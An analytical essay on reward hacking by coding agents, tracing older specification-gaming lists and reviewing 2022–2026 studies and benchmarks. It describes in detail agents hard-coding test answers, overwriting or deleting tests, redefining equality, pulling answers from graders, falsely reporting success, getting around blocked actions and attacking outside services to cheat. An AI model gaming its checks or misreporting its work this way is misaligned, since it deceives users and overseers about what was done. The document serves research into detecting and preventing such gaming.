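The grades below apply to the passages about gaming, rewards or faulty code.

| Text | Date | What the system exploits | Code or tests in the passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | Partial measures and the devices that compute rewards | Testing as a remedy | General warning |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | Errors in a reward model, or its code | Software engineering as a future task | General warning |
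| Everitt and colleagues | August 2019, revised March 2021 | The program that computes the reward | The reward program's source code | General warning |
| *Alignment of Language Agents* | March 2021 | Learned rewards and human judges | None; natural language only | General warning |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | September 2021, revised June 2022 | Proxies and monitors | None; Volkswagen's emissions tests | General warning |
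| Rudner and Toner | December 2021 | Any simplified objective | None | General warning |
| Cotra, with the *Appendices* | July 2022 | Human raters, logs and recorded scores | Writing software as a training task | General warning, closest to test tampering |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | July 2022 | Nothing; the code only looks correct | Code, but not tests | Warning about faulty code, not gaming |
| *RL as code* | August 2022 | Nothing; the complaint is low accuracy | Unit tests as a training signal | Not a warning about gaming |
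| Skalse and colleagues | September 2022 | Almost any imperfect reward | None | General warning, in the form of a theorem |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2022, revised 2025 | Users and their feedback | Building software | General warning |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | October 2022 | People who approve code | Both, but the system does not game the tests | More specific than a general warning, but about bribery |
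| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | June 2023 | Any proxy | School tests only | General warning |

### Where a forecast could still turn up

Most of these texts are papers by AI safety researchers, and all are in English. The table leaves out several other likely places to look for a forecast about tests. Roman Yampolskiy has written about predicting AI failures from past ones. Paul Christiano published many essays on how training could go wrong, and Cotra wrote others besides the one above. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like", a story set in the years when coding agents arrived. Pan and colleagues ran experiments on misspecified rewards in 2022.

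Software engineers' writing may be an even better place to look. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test first and then just enough code to pass it, often starting with a function that returns the expected answer as a constant. Someone who taught this method could easily have guessed that a machine would stop there if nobody asked for more. But a programmer would probably have called this hard-coding, stubbing or cheating, so a search for "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" would miss the prediction. Forum comments are even harder to search, and people can edit or delete them.

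Researchers who study test gaming have a reason to cite any early forecast of it, so their citations offer an indirect check. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to reward hacking, credits the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues with recognising the problem and work from 2022 with defining it. For cheating on coding tests, it cites an experiment from 2025. *CheatBench* (2026), a study of agents that game their evaluations, traces the early warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, then cites work on game-like environments and the manipulation of reward channels. The early works cited in the two papers are general. This is modest evidence that no well-known forecast exists, but academics mostly cite other academics, and neither paper was a search for the first prediction.

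A failed search is always weaker evidence than a successful one. One sentence with a reliable date would prove that somebody made the forecast, however poor the rest of the search was. The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a forecast exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that one exists is

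p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose that, before the search, the probability that someone had printed a forecast was 50%. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a forecast if one existed, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability is still about 41%. These numbers are illustrative, but 90% is more realistic for prominent papers on AI safety, and 30% or less for programmers' blogs and old forum threads. The best-known warnings therefore probably did not include a forecast of test gaming, but it is much less certain that nobody made one.

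## 2022 to 2026: when trained coding models did each of these things

Google's model hard-coded an answer in 2021 although its training had never rewarded it for passing tests. AI developers then began to train models on test results, and by the end of 2025 there were published reports of language models doing all four things. Experimenters set up the conditions for some of these cases, but others came up in ordinary training or use.

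### Tests as a training reward

CodeRL, in 2022, and RLTF, in 2023, were early methods that used unit test results to reward code-writing models. The reward changed the likely cause of gaming from imitating training text to selecting whatever passes the tests. A model trained only to predict text will hard-code an answer about as often as similar text does. Training with the reward makes any passing attempt more probable, however it passed, so a trick that first appears by accident can become common. GenProg also kept tricks that raised its score, but only in the program it was repairing, while a trained model can use a trick on new problems.

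*Steering RL Training* followed this process from start to finish in Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt named the function that checked each solution, run_tests(), but did not mention that the model could replace it by defining its own version. Before training, the model gamed the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, gamed answers outnumbered correct ones in every run.

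The researchers then evaluated the trained models with the test function under other names. About 79% of the time, the models gave a wrong answer and a test function that accepted it. In another 14% of cases, they replaced the function even though their answer was correct. Some of the replacements did nothing, and others checked only a few cases whose answers the model had hard-coded. When the researchers trained the same model without the loophole, it gamed the tests about 0% of the time.

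The trick was rare at the start, but that gave little protection. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, so at a rate of 0.09%, about one problem in 70 would have at least one attempt that gamed the tests. Suppose that attempt passes and the other 15 fail. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the formula for FrogNano gives the trick an advantage of about +3.9. If eight of the 16 attempts had passed honestly, each would have had an advantage of only +1. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems the model cannot yet solve, because no other attempts pass.

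Comparisons between finished models also suggest that training is responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four gamed their specifications more often after the training, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% on non-coding tasks and 301%, or about fourfold, on coding tasks. Part of this may reflect greater ability, since before the training the models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to game it.

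*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. According to a summary in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### The first reports of each act

Special-casing appeared first, in the Woodall function of August 2021, and was probably a product of imitation. It also appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic attributed the model's special-casing at least partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded it.

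Overwriting first appeared in an experiment designed to study it. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were deliberately easy to game. The gaming escalated from simple to severe forms, and the models occasionally rewrote the code that computed their own reward. Rewriting that code is the same kind of act as changing a test harness, although the code was not a suite of unit tests.

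In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that produced false reports of success. During reinforcement learning, an early version of one of the company's reasoning models had learned, without anyone intending it, to exploit its test harness, for example by ending the program before all the tests had run.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported many more examples. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating, but models from several developers still modified tests or scoring code, or found the answers the graders used.

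*METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprinted three of the examples, all from OpenAI's o3. In the first, the task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In the second, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. In the third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

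METR found models gaming their scoring in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did so in all 21 runs. In RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which METR suggested made the function easier to bypass and might have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

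The earliest deletion is less certain, because the evidence comes from users' reports rather than experiments. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) quotes a developer who complained that year that a coding assistant facing failed tests "just casually deleted my test file". A reader of Kokotajlo's post described Claude 3.7 repeatedly asking permission to delete unit tests and hard-code the expected answers.

| Act | Earliest recorded case in any system | First report in a language model | Gap |
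|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | No exact match; the nearest is digital organisms that recognised test inputs (in print by 2018) | August 2021: the Woodall function, without a test reward | About 3 years |
| Deleting or emptying | GenProg deletes its answer file (2010 paper, retold in 2013) | 2025: a developer's coding assistant, in ordinary use | About 15 years |
| Overwriting | No exact match; the nearest is Eurisko altering its records of credit (1980s) | 2024: reward code, in an experiment set up for the purpose; by June 2025: tests and scoring code | About 40 years |
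| False report of success | GenProg's crashing PHP interpreter (2013) | March 2025: an OpenAI reasoning model, learned in training | About 12 years |

The three kinds of tampering may have been reported earlier than the dates given here. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues date the run of well-known cases among reasoning models to late 2024. A 2023 study by Zelikman and colleagues, in which language models improve their own code-improving programs, is also a likely place to find earlier reports.

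Given the long gap, Cotra's essay of July 2022 was probably early enough to have forecast tampering with tests, but a long gap does not mean that anyone made a forecast in that time. The gaps also do not measure how similar the cases are. GenProg deleted its answer file through random edits, whereas a coding assistant can read the test file and the error message before it deletes anything.

### EvilGenie: hard-coding and edited tests

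Individual reports show that an act is possible but not how common it is. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues measured how often agents gamed tests on problems they could usually solve honestly. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. An agent had ten minutes per problem and could read, edit and run every file in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, most of the tests and the script that ran them.

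One study tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex hard-coded answers once (0.7%), Claude Code three times (2.1%) and Gemini never. Claude Code hard-coded answers to only a few of the tests each time, and usually still failed the visible ones. In many of these cases it then attempted an honest solution. A study that looked for gaming only among passing programs would miss most of this hard-coding.

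Gemini was the only agent to alter its testing files. In one run it edited the testing script after a failure, apparently to correct a suspected fault in how the script handled input and output. The edit also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, although Gemini's solution also passed the original script. In another 3.4% of runs, Gemini deleted test files after passing. No agent in this part of the study used an edit or deletion to get a wrong program accepted.

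The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or too strict. One asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but its test accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers for four of the nine, Claude Code for three and Gemini for two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate. It is also debatable whether this was gaming, because an agent that solves the problem and then adds the one answer the test accepts has arguably served its user well.

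Gabor and colleagues also compared seven models using the same basic tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a notably high rate of gaming on problems with sound tests, which fits Anthropic's account of its training. Later Anthropic models gamed their tests less, but the rate across all the models showed no significant trend over time. The problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may do more of their gaming on harder tasks that EvilGenie did not include.

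*ImpossibleBench* gave agents coding tasks whose tests had been changed to contradict the written instructions. It told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, but only 2.9% of a similar set based on LiveCodeBench. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that special-cased the tests, changed how comparisons worked, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return different answers for the same input.

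How often a model cheated depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, so a cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test instead of writing code to satisfy it. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary problems.

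### SpecBench: visible and held-out tests

SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, uses programs too long for anyone to review easily, unlike the solutions to EvilGenie's short problems. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent sees tests that check each feature separately. The held-out tests check combinations of the same features, which the written specification also requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

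Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap of a program c as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests that it passes and s_test the share of held-out tests. Every model they tried could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. The gap was larger for longer tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. By that trend, it would rise by about 50 points between the shortest task and the longest. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

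In the most striking case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and recorded what they printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table matching each test program to its recorded output. Its "compiler" recognised a test program by its hash, a short code calculated from the text, and produced instructions to print the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

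Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program controlling the agent selected the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. The two programs fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, since the one with the higher visible score was worse at the real task. GenProg could not have special-cased tests on this scale.

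Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap had other causes. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information when a query combined features. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao's team does not consider this deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if they were simply worse at building large systems. Despite its name, the reward hacking gap measures overfitting to tests, and gaming is only one of its causes.

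Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised the gap for the compiler by 25 points. Qi and colleagues had found something similar with GenProg, where better tests ruled out wrong patches but did not enable the search to find correct ones.

### Late 2026: one per cent or eighty?

In newer measurements, cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives far higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%)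 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

Rates were much higher on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported September rates ranging from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gave newer results of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next-best model and 78% for Grok.

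The two benchmarks test different kinds of cheating. CheatBench covers ten kinds of task, including mathematics, research and programming, and plants a ready-made answer in every scenario. The instructions do not expressly forbid using the answer, but relying on it counts as cheating when the purpose of the task is to do the work. Gray Swan runs 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could easily avoid such acts and still use the planted answers in CheatBench.

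Both sets of results cover the same version of Claude Opus 5.5, so they show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Its rate was 4.1% at Gray Swan (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%) and 11% on CheatBench. This difference is real but much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Much of the remaining gap between those figures probably comes from comparing different models or versions. The contrast between 0.8% and 48.2% for Astra is harder to interpret because Infobae does not specify which version CheatBench tested.

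Results also vary within a single benchmark. Infobae reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports, so an average over ten kinds of task depends heavily on which ten the researchers chose. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's researchers, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, which fits the effect of the prompts in *ImpossibleBench*.

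Neither figure measures how often agents game unit tests, so Gray Swan's 0.8% does not show that the best coding agents have stopped doing it. Even a low rate matters when an agent works all day. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of the situations that allow it, and each situation is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 such situations is about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%.

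Test gaming was still a practical problem for evaluators in July 2026, when METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, and one about ten times longer if they count as successes.

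### Behaviour with no counterpart in the lists

Some of what coding agents did, such as copying a person's finished solution, had no close precedent in the catalogues. SWE-bench uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, so later versions of the software contain the answers. Gabor and colleagues cite a September 2025 report of agents that looked at these later changes. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, also treat looking up newer code as cheating. In a separate set of security puzzles, they found that GPT-5 had used solutions from the internet in three cases and o3 in one.

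The closest catalogue entry is the image classifier that inferred labels from where files were stored on a hard drive. But that system exploited an accidental pattern, while a coding agent can search for an existing fix, recognise it and adapt it. Held-out tests do not expose this copying, because the copied fix is correct. A user who only wants the fault fixed may be happy with it, but the benchmark score becomes misleading because it counts the fix as evidence of an ability the agent did not demonstrate.

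In a METR task about programming contests, o3 also often wrote code to read solutions as if they were available, when they were not. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, although it was unsure whether trying to read nonexistent answers was cheating. GenProg worked without such assumptions about its tests and could find only exploits that worked, and only by chance.

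An even clearer difference is that language models can describe what the user wants and still disregard it. When METR asked models about cheating strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they understood what users wanted. In a more direct example from CheatBench, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then opened the file with its next command.

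Such statements do not reliably show what caused the behaviour, since a model may produce the expected words about honesty without their affecting what it does next. They do show that the model could represent the user's wishes. Chen and colleagues' test for misalignment requires that a model can do what the user wants and can identify what that is. The Woodall function gave no evidence of either ability. The statements by o3 and Claude are evidence of the second, but a model that has failed seven times may lack the first.

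Agents can also describe work they have not delivered. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table for web pages as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. The tests had to run on a demonstration page that was meant to use the library. In 7 of the 12 runs with the tests available, the agent put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the page, and the corresponding library code was missing or unused. One agent reported a finished set of components and 222 passed tests, but had written a single 1,758-line file and no library.

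The false report was the agent's own description of its work. Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were accurate and the page behaved as required. The harness also correctly reported what the page could do. The boats, simulated creatures and repair programs in the catalogues could not write descriptions of their work.

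## 2025 and 2026: the argument over how much credit the lists deserve

Once coding agents were gaming their tests, people writing about the problem began to present the older cases as precedents. Most of them described a resemblance, and explicit claims that the lists had predicted coding agents are hard to find. The argument about credit is therefore mainly about what a reader could have inferred from the lists.

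### Who cites the lists, and for what

In early 2025, after Anthropic described special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI safety researcher commented online that reinforcement learning was becoming important again and that people should expect "old failure modes" to return. The researcher did not name a list and was predicting more of a problem that had already been reported.

Research papers tend to begin their histories of specification gaming with the lists. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2020 post when they say that reinforcement learning agents commonly exploit flawed evaluations, then write that the phenomenon "has extended to LLMs" (large language models). They claim continuity between old systems and new ones, but don't claim that anyone foresaw the extension.

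In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) arranges the cases as a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks. The "early examples" are the circling boat, the robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball, and a simulated body that slid along the ground because of a bug. Rogero arranged the cases after the fact and does not say that the first stage gave anyone reason to expect the later ones.

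None of Rogero's three examples involves a test suite. METR also used the boat example when it compared o3 with earlier systems. The GenProg variant that deleted its answer file would have been a much better precedent.

### The inference, premise by premise

A reader in 2021 could have reached the right conclusion by an argument like this:

1. Optimising a score tends to find the gaps between the score and what the designer wants.
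2. Test suites have such gaps.
3. Developers will optimise code-writing models against test suites.
4. So those models will exploit the gaps in their tests.

The lists offered different amounts of support for each step.

| Step | What the lists offered | What had to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation finds gaps | Dozens of cases from many kinds of system | How often it happens, since the lists left out the systems that behaved |
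| Tests have gaps | Two GenProg entries | The 2015 studies of program repair, and ordinary knowledge of testing |
| Developers will train on tests | Nothing | Machine-learning research, such as the Codex paper's remarks on reward signals and CodeRL in 2022 |
| Models will exploit the gaps | One program that deleted its answers | Evidence that training finds exploits and makes them habitual |

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that training will come across an exploit often enough to reinforce it, which may not happen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce gaming, and suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. Yet in *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen 3 model learned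 to replace its test function within about 100 training steps. This may be because the same trick worked on every problem there, so the model did not need to carry it from one problem to another.

Some made-up numbers show how much the lists could have contributed. Suppose a reader took it as certain that tests have gaps, and gave a 70% chance that developers would train on them. Suppose the reader also gave an 80% chance that training would then come across an exploit, and an 80% chance that it would reinforce one it had found. The probability of the conclusion is

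0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 45%.

If the lists raised the last figure to 95%, the result would rise from 45% to about 53%. Definite news that a company was training on tests would have raised the result to 64%. The lists' best evidence was for a step that many readers already found plausible.

The argument also fails to cover the first real case, in which Google's model hard-coded the Woodall answer in 2021 without any training on test results. Someone relying on the argument would have predicted the behaviour but expected it to require such training.

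### Would the lists have matched anything?

A reader with a loose standard of similarity can find a precedent for almost any misbehaviour among 62 entries. If "interfered with how it was measured" counts as a match, the lists anticipated all four ways of gaming a test suite, but that standard is broad enough to cover Volkswagen's emissions software too.

A stricter rule requires the same act on the same kind of object. By that rule, only deletion matches. The digital organisms and Eurisko are only analogies for special-casing and overwriting, and the spreadsheet leaves out the PHP crash that counted as a pass.

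The entry about the deleted answer file describes exactly what coding agents do, rather than something similar. This answers the charge that the lists match only because they are vague, though the answer relies on that one entry.

Some cases match nothing on the lists, which is evidence that the lists are not so vague that they fit everything. For example, no entry closely resembles an agent that copies a programmer's finished fix. The closest match is in the opening of the 2020 post, where Krakovna and colleagues describe a student who copies another student's homework. They used this example of human behaviour to explain specification gaming, and did not suggest that an AI system would do the same.

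### Goodhart's law and programmers' experience

Another objection is that nobody needed the lists to foresee this. Goodhart's law, a much older principle from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking*, an entry in a software developer's online glossary, uses the law to explain why an agent rewarded for passing tests learns to edit them, without relying on examples of boats or robots. Programmers who had seen colleagues write code just to satisfy a test could have reasoned the same way.

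This objection is largely right about special-casing. The triangle program in the 2019 review of program repair showed the whole trick, and readers needed only to know how tests work to understand it. But the glossary entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because its author wrote it after agents had edited their tests, and an explanation that seems obvious now may not have occurred to anyone beforehand.

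Goodhart's law is also less helpful with deletion. It concerns measures that people can satisfy without doing what was meant to be measured, whereas deleting the answer file breaks the measuring instrument, which a system can do only if it has access to the file. The GenProg entry showed that software with no concept of a test could do this by accident, so a programmer who thought cheating required intent could have learned from it.

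### Random edits, imitation and trained models

Some researchers think the old cases and the new ones have different causes. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argues that earlier systems usually stumbled on their exploits through random exploration, whereas recent models often reason about how their work will be evaluated. In one example, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to simulate the effect of training. Random edits would be very unlikely to produce such a convincing fake.

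METR makes a similar distinction. The boat's controller had no general knowledge of what people wanted from a race, so it could not have known that it was gaming one. By contrast, when METR asked o3 whether its plan to copy the grader's answer followed the user's intention, o3 answered no in all ten trials.

The difference is real, but a 2025 system falls between the two groups. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Unlike in GenProg, language models proposed the changes, but an evolutionary process still kept whatever scored well. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that this combination can also find ways to trick the checks.

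GenProg is a good guide for predicting that a flawed check will produce false passes, because selection alone is enough to produce them. The causes matter more for predicting what the exploits will look like or what will stop them, since both depend heavily on whether the system can read the test harness.

### No rates and no dates

The lists also contained no estimate of how often a system would game its tests or when language models would start doing so. It is hard to give much credit to a prediction without a date, because it can never turn out to be wrong.

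Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how often tasks are exploited. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite an estimate that AI developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task. Suppose a check for loopholes costs $50 per task, and an exploited task wastes all $2,400. The check is then worth buying if the chance of exploitation is above about 2%. A buyer can't learn from a collection of failures whether a task's risk is that high.

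But the rate hardly matters when a precaution takes little effort. One recorded case is reason enough to store the expected answers where the program cannot delete them, so for decisions like this the deleted-file entry was as useful as a measured rate.

### Passing tests and wanting reward

There is little published criticism of the credit the lists get, perhaps because so few people have called them forecasts. The nearest dispute is about a different prediction. In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning would not produce systems whose main aim is reward itself. When coding models began to game their tests, people asked whether this proved him wrong.

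Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, answers that the question confuses reward optimisation with specification gaming. A reward optimiser tries to raise the numerical reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Hard-coding the answers to unit tests is specification gaming, and Turner puts almost all the reward hacking seen in 2025 in that category. On this view, the 2025 behaviour does not vindicate writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Turner criticises for arguing in 2022 that systems trained by reinforcement learning would pursue reward itself.

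Turner's evidence includes the "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" experiment, in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the researchers had nudged it in that direction. Turner also admits to starting a post that conceded a partial mistake about reward hacking, before remembering that the original essay was not about specification gaming. If an author can misremember what an essay predicted, readers can easily misremember other people's old warnings.

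Some readers of Turner's essay doubted that the line is clear. One mentioned an AI system that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which looks like tampering with the reward. Another replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function, not part of it. On that view, a coding agent that deletes its tests is also changing an input, although this would count as tampering under the division Leike and colleagues made in 2018. A third reader doubted that the distinction would change anyone's plans, since the behaviour is nearly the same except when a system can overwrite the reward number directly.

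Later evidence complicates Turner's position. Rogero describes a 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which human instructions conflicted with the preferences of a grading algorithm. The model o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. This is closer to seeking reward than hard-coding an answer is, but it is not an attempt to change the reward signal itself, which Turner requires before conceding.

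The distinction favours the lists, because they recorded what systems did and made no general claim about what those systems wanted. GenProg deleted its answers without wanting anything. A reader who took that entry at face value would have expected the behaviour whether or not future models cared about reward, while a reader of the theoretical warnings might have expected it only from a system that did.

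### What a careful reader in 2021 would have got wrong

METR's results with o3 suggest that gaming does not fade as systems come to understand what people want, though someone who relied on the entries alone would probably have expected it to. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts. The model planned to game the scoring in 16 runs with the original prompt, 19 when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended, and 14 when told not to reward hack. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to distinguish these figures reliably, but they show that plain instructions did not fix the problem, although a more specific instruction worked on GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*.

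Readers of the lists would also have trusted repairs too much. In many of the old stories, researchers found the bug, fixed it and continued. Coding agents often look for a way around the fix. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The digital organisms had also adapted to one countermeasure after another, but they could not leave the experiment.

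Readers of the lists would probably also have misjudged where the gaming would happen. The boat exploited the score it was trained on, in the game where it was trained. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes this from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task it has been given, whether or not it is rewarded. o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations, and METR attributes its cheating there to a habit it learned in training. Little in the lists would have prepared a reader for cheating that carried over from one task to another.

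Rogero finds mixed evidence for the 2020 post's suggestion that more capable models would game their tests more. A study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models gamed their tests less. On Thaman's benchmark, models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes resumed gaming on harder versions. This may explain the mixed results, since gaming may depend on how hard a task is for the model attempting it, which a ranking of models by ability does not capture.

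### Weimer's three questions and the empty kernel

One of Sakana's exploits is a good test of Weimer's 2013 advice to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass.

Sakana's evaluation ran a trusted kernel and then the new kernel on the same input, and compared their outputs. The trusted kernel left its answer in memory. The new kernel reused that memory for its own output and did no calculation, so the evaluation compared the old answer with itself. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, compared this to a system marking its own homework. An outsider spotted the exploit after Sakana had released the kernels.

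Weimer's first question would have caught the exploit, provided that the tester tried the right sort of empty program in the real harness. An infinite loop would not have passed, because it never produces an output to compare, and a program that always crashes would have passed only if the harness mishandled the crash. An empty program that returned nothing would also have failed. But a kernel that reserved space for its output and left it untouched could have passed if it ran straight after the trusted kernel. Someone who considered the question only on paper would probably have concluded that an empty program could not pass, since it calculates nothing and the evaluation requires a correct answer.

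The same exploit appears among the common patterns in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The lab recommends a further check based on the physical limits of the chip. Multiplying two square matrices with N = 4,096 rows each takes about 2N³ operations, or 137 billion. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations a second, so the shortest possible time is

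137 billion / 990 trillion ≈ 0.14 milliseconds.

A kernel that finishes in less than the minimum possible time cannot have done the work. If a kernel that did the work took 0.2 milliseconds, one that seemed 50 times faster would take 0.004 milliseconds, far below that minimum. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's follow-up study, reports false speedups of 50 to 120 times. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks from KernelBench, their newer system's average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49.

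Weimer's questions work less well against o3's trick of redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. They look for programs that do too little, such as an empty program, which would fail here because it doesn't redefine anything.

The deleted-file entry suggests a fourth question, which is whether the program can reach the answer it will be compared with. Asking it would have exposed the leftover memory in Sakana's evaluation and the o3 program that searched the grader for its answer, as well as GenProg's original deletion. It would not have exposed the redefined comparison. Still, that one spreadsheet entry would have helped more against the exploits of 2025 than Weimer's three questions.

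### Whether the builders of training environments used the lists

The people best placed to use such a question are those who build training environments, which combine tasks with the tools a model may use and the graders that score it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. The interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that achieving it took "many many iterations". The article does not mention the lists, and it suggests that builders learn how to achieve this resistance by watching models beat their graders.

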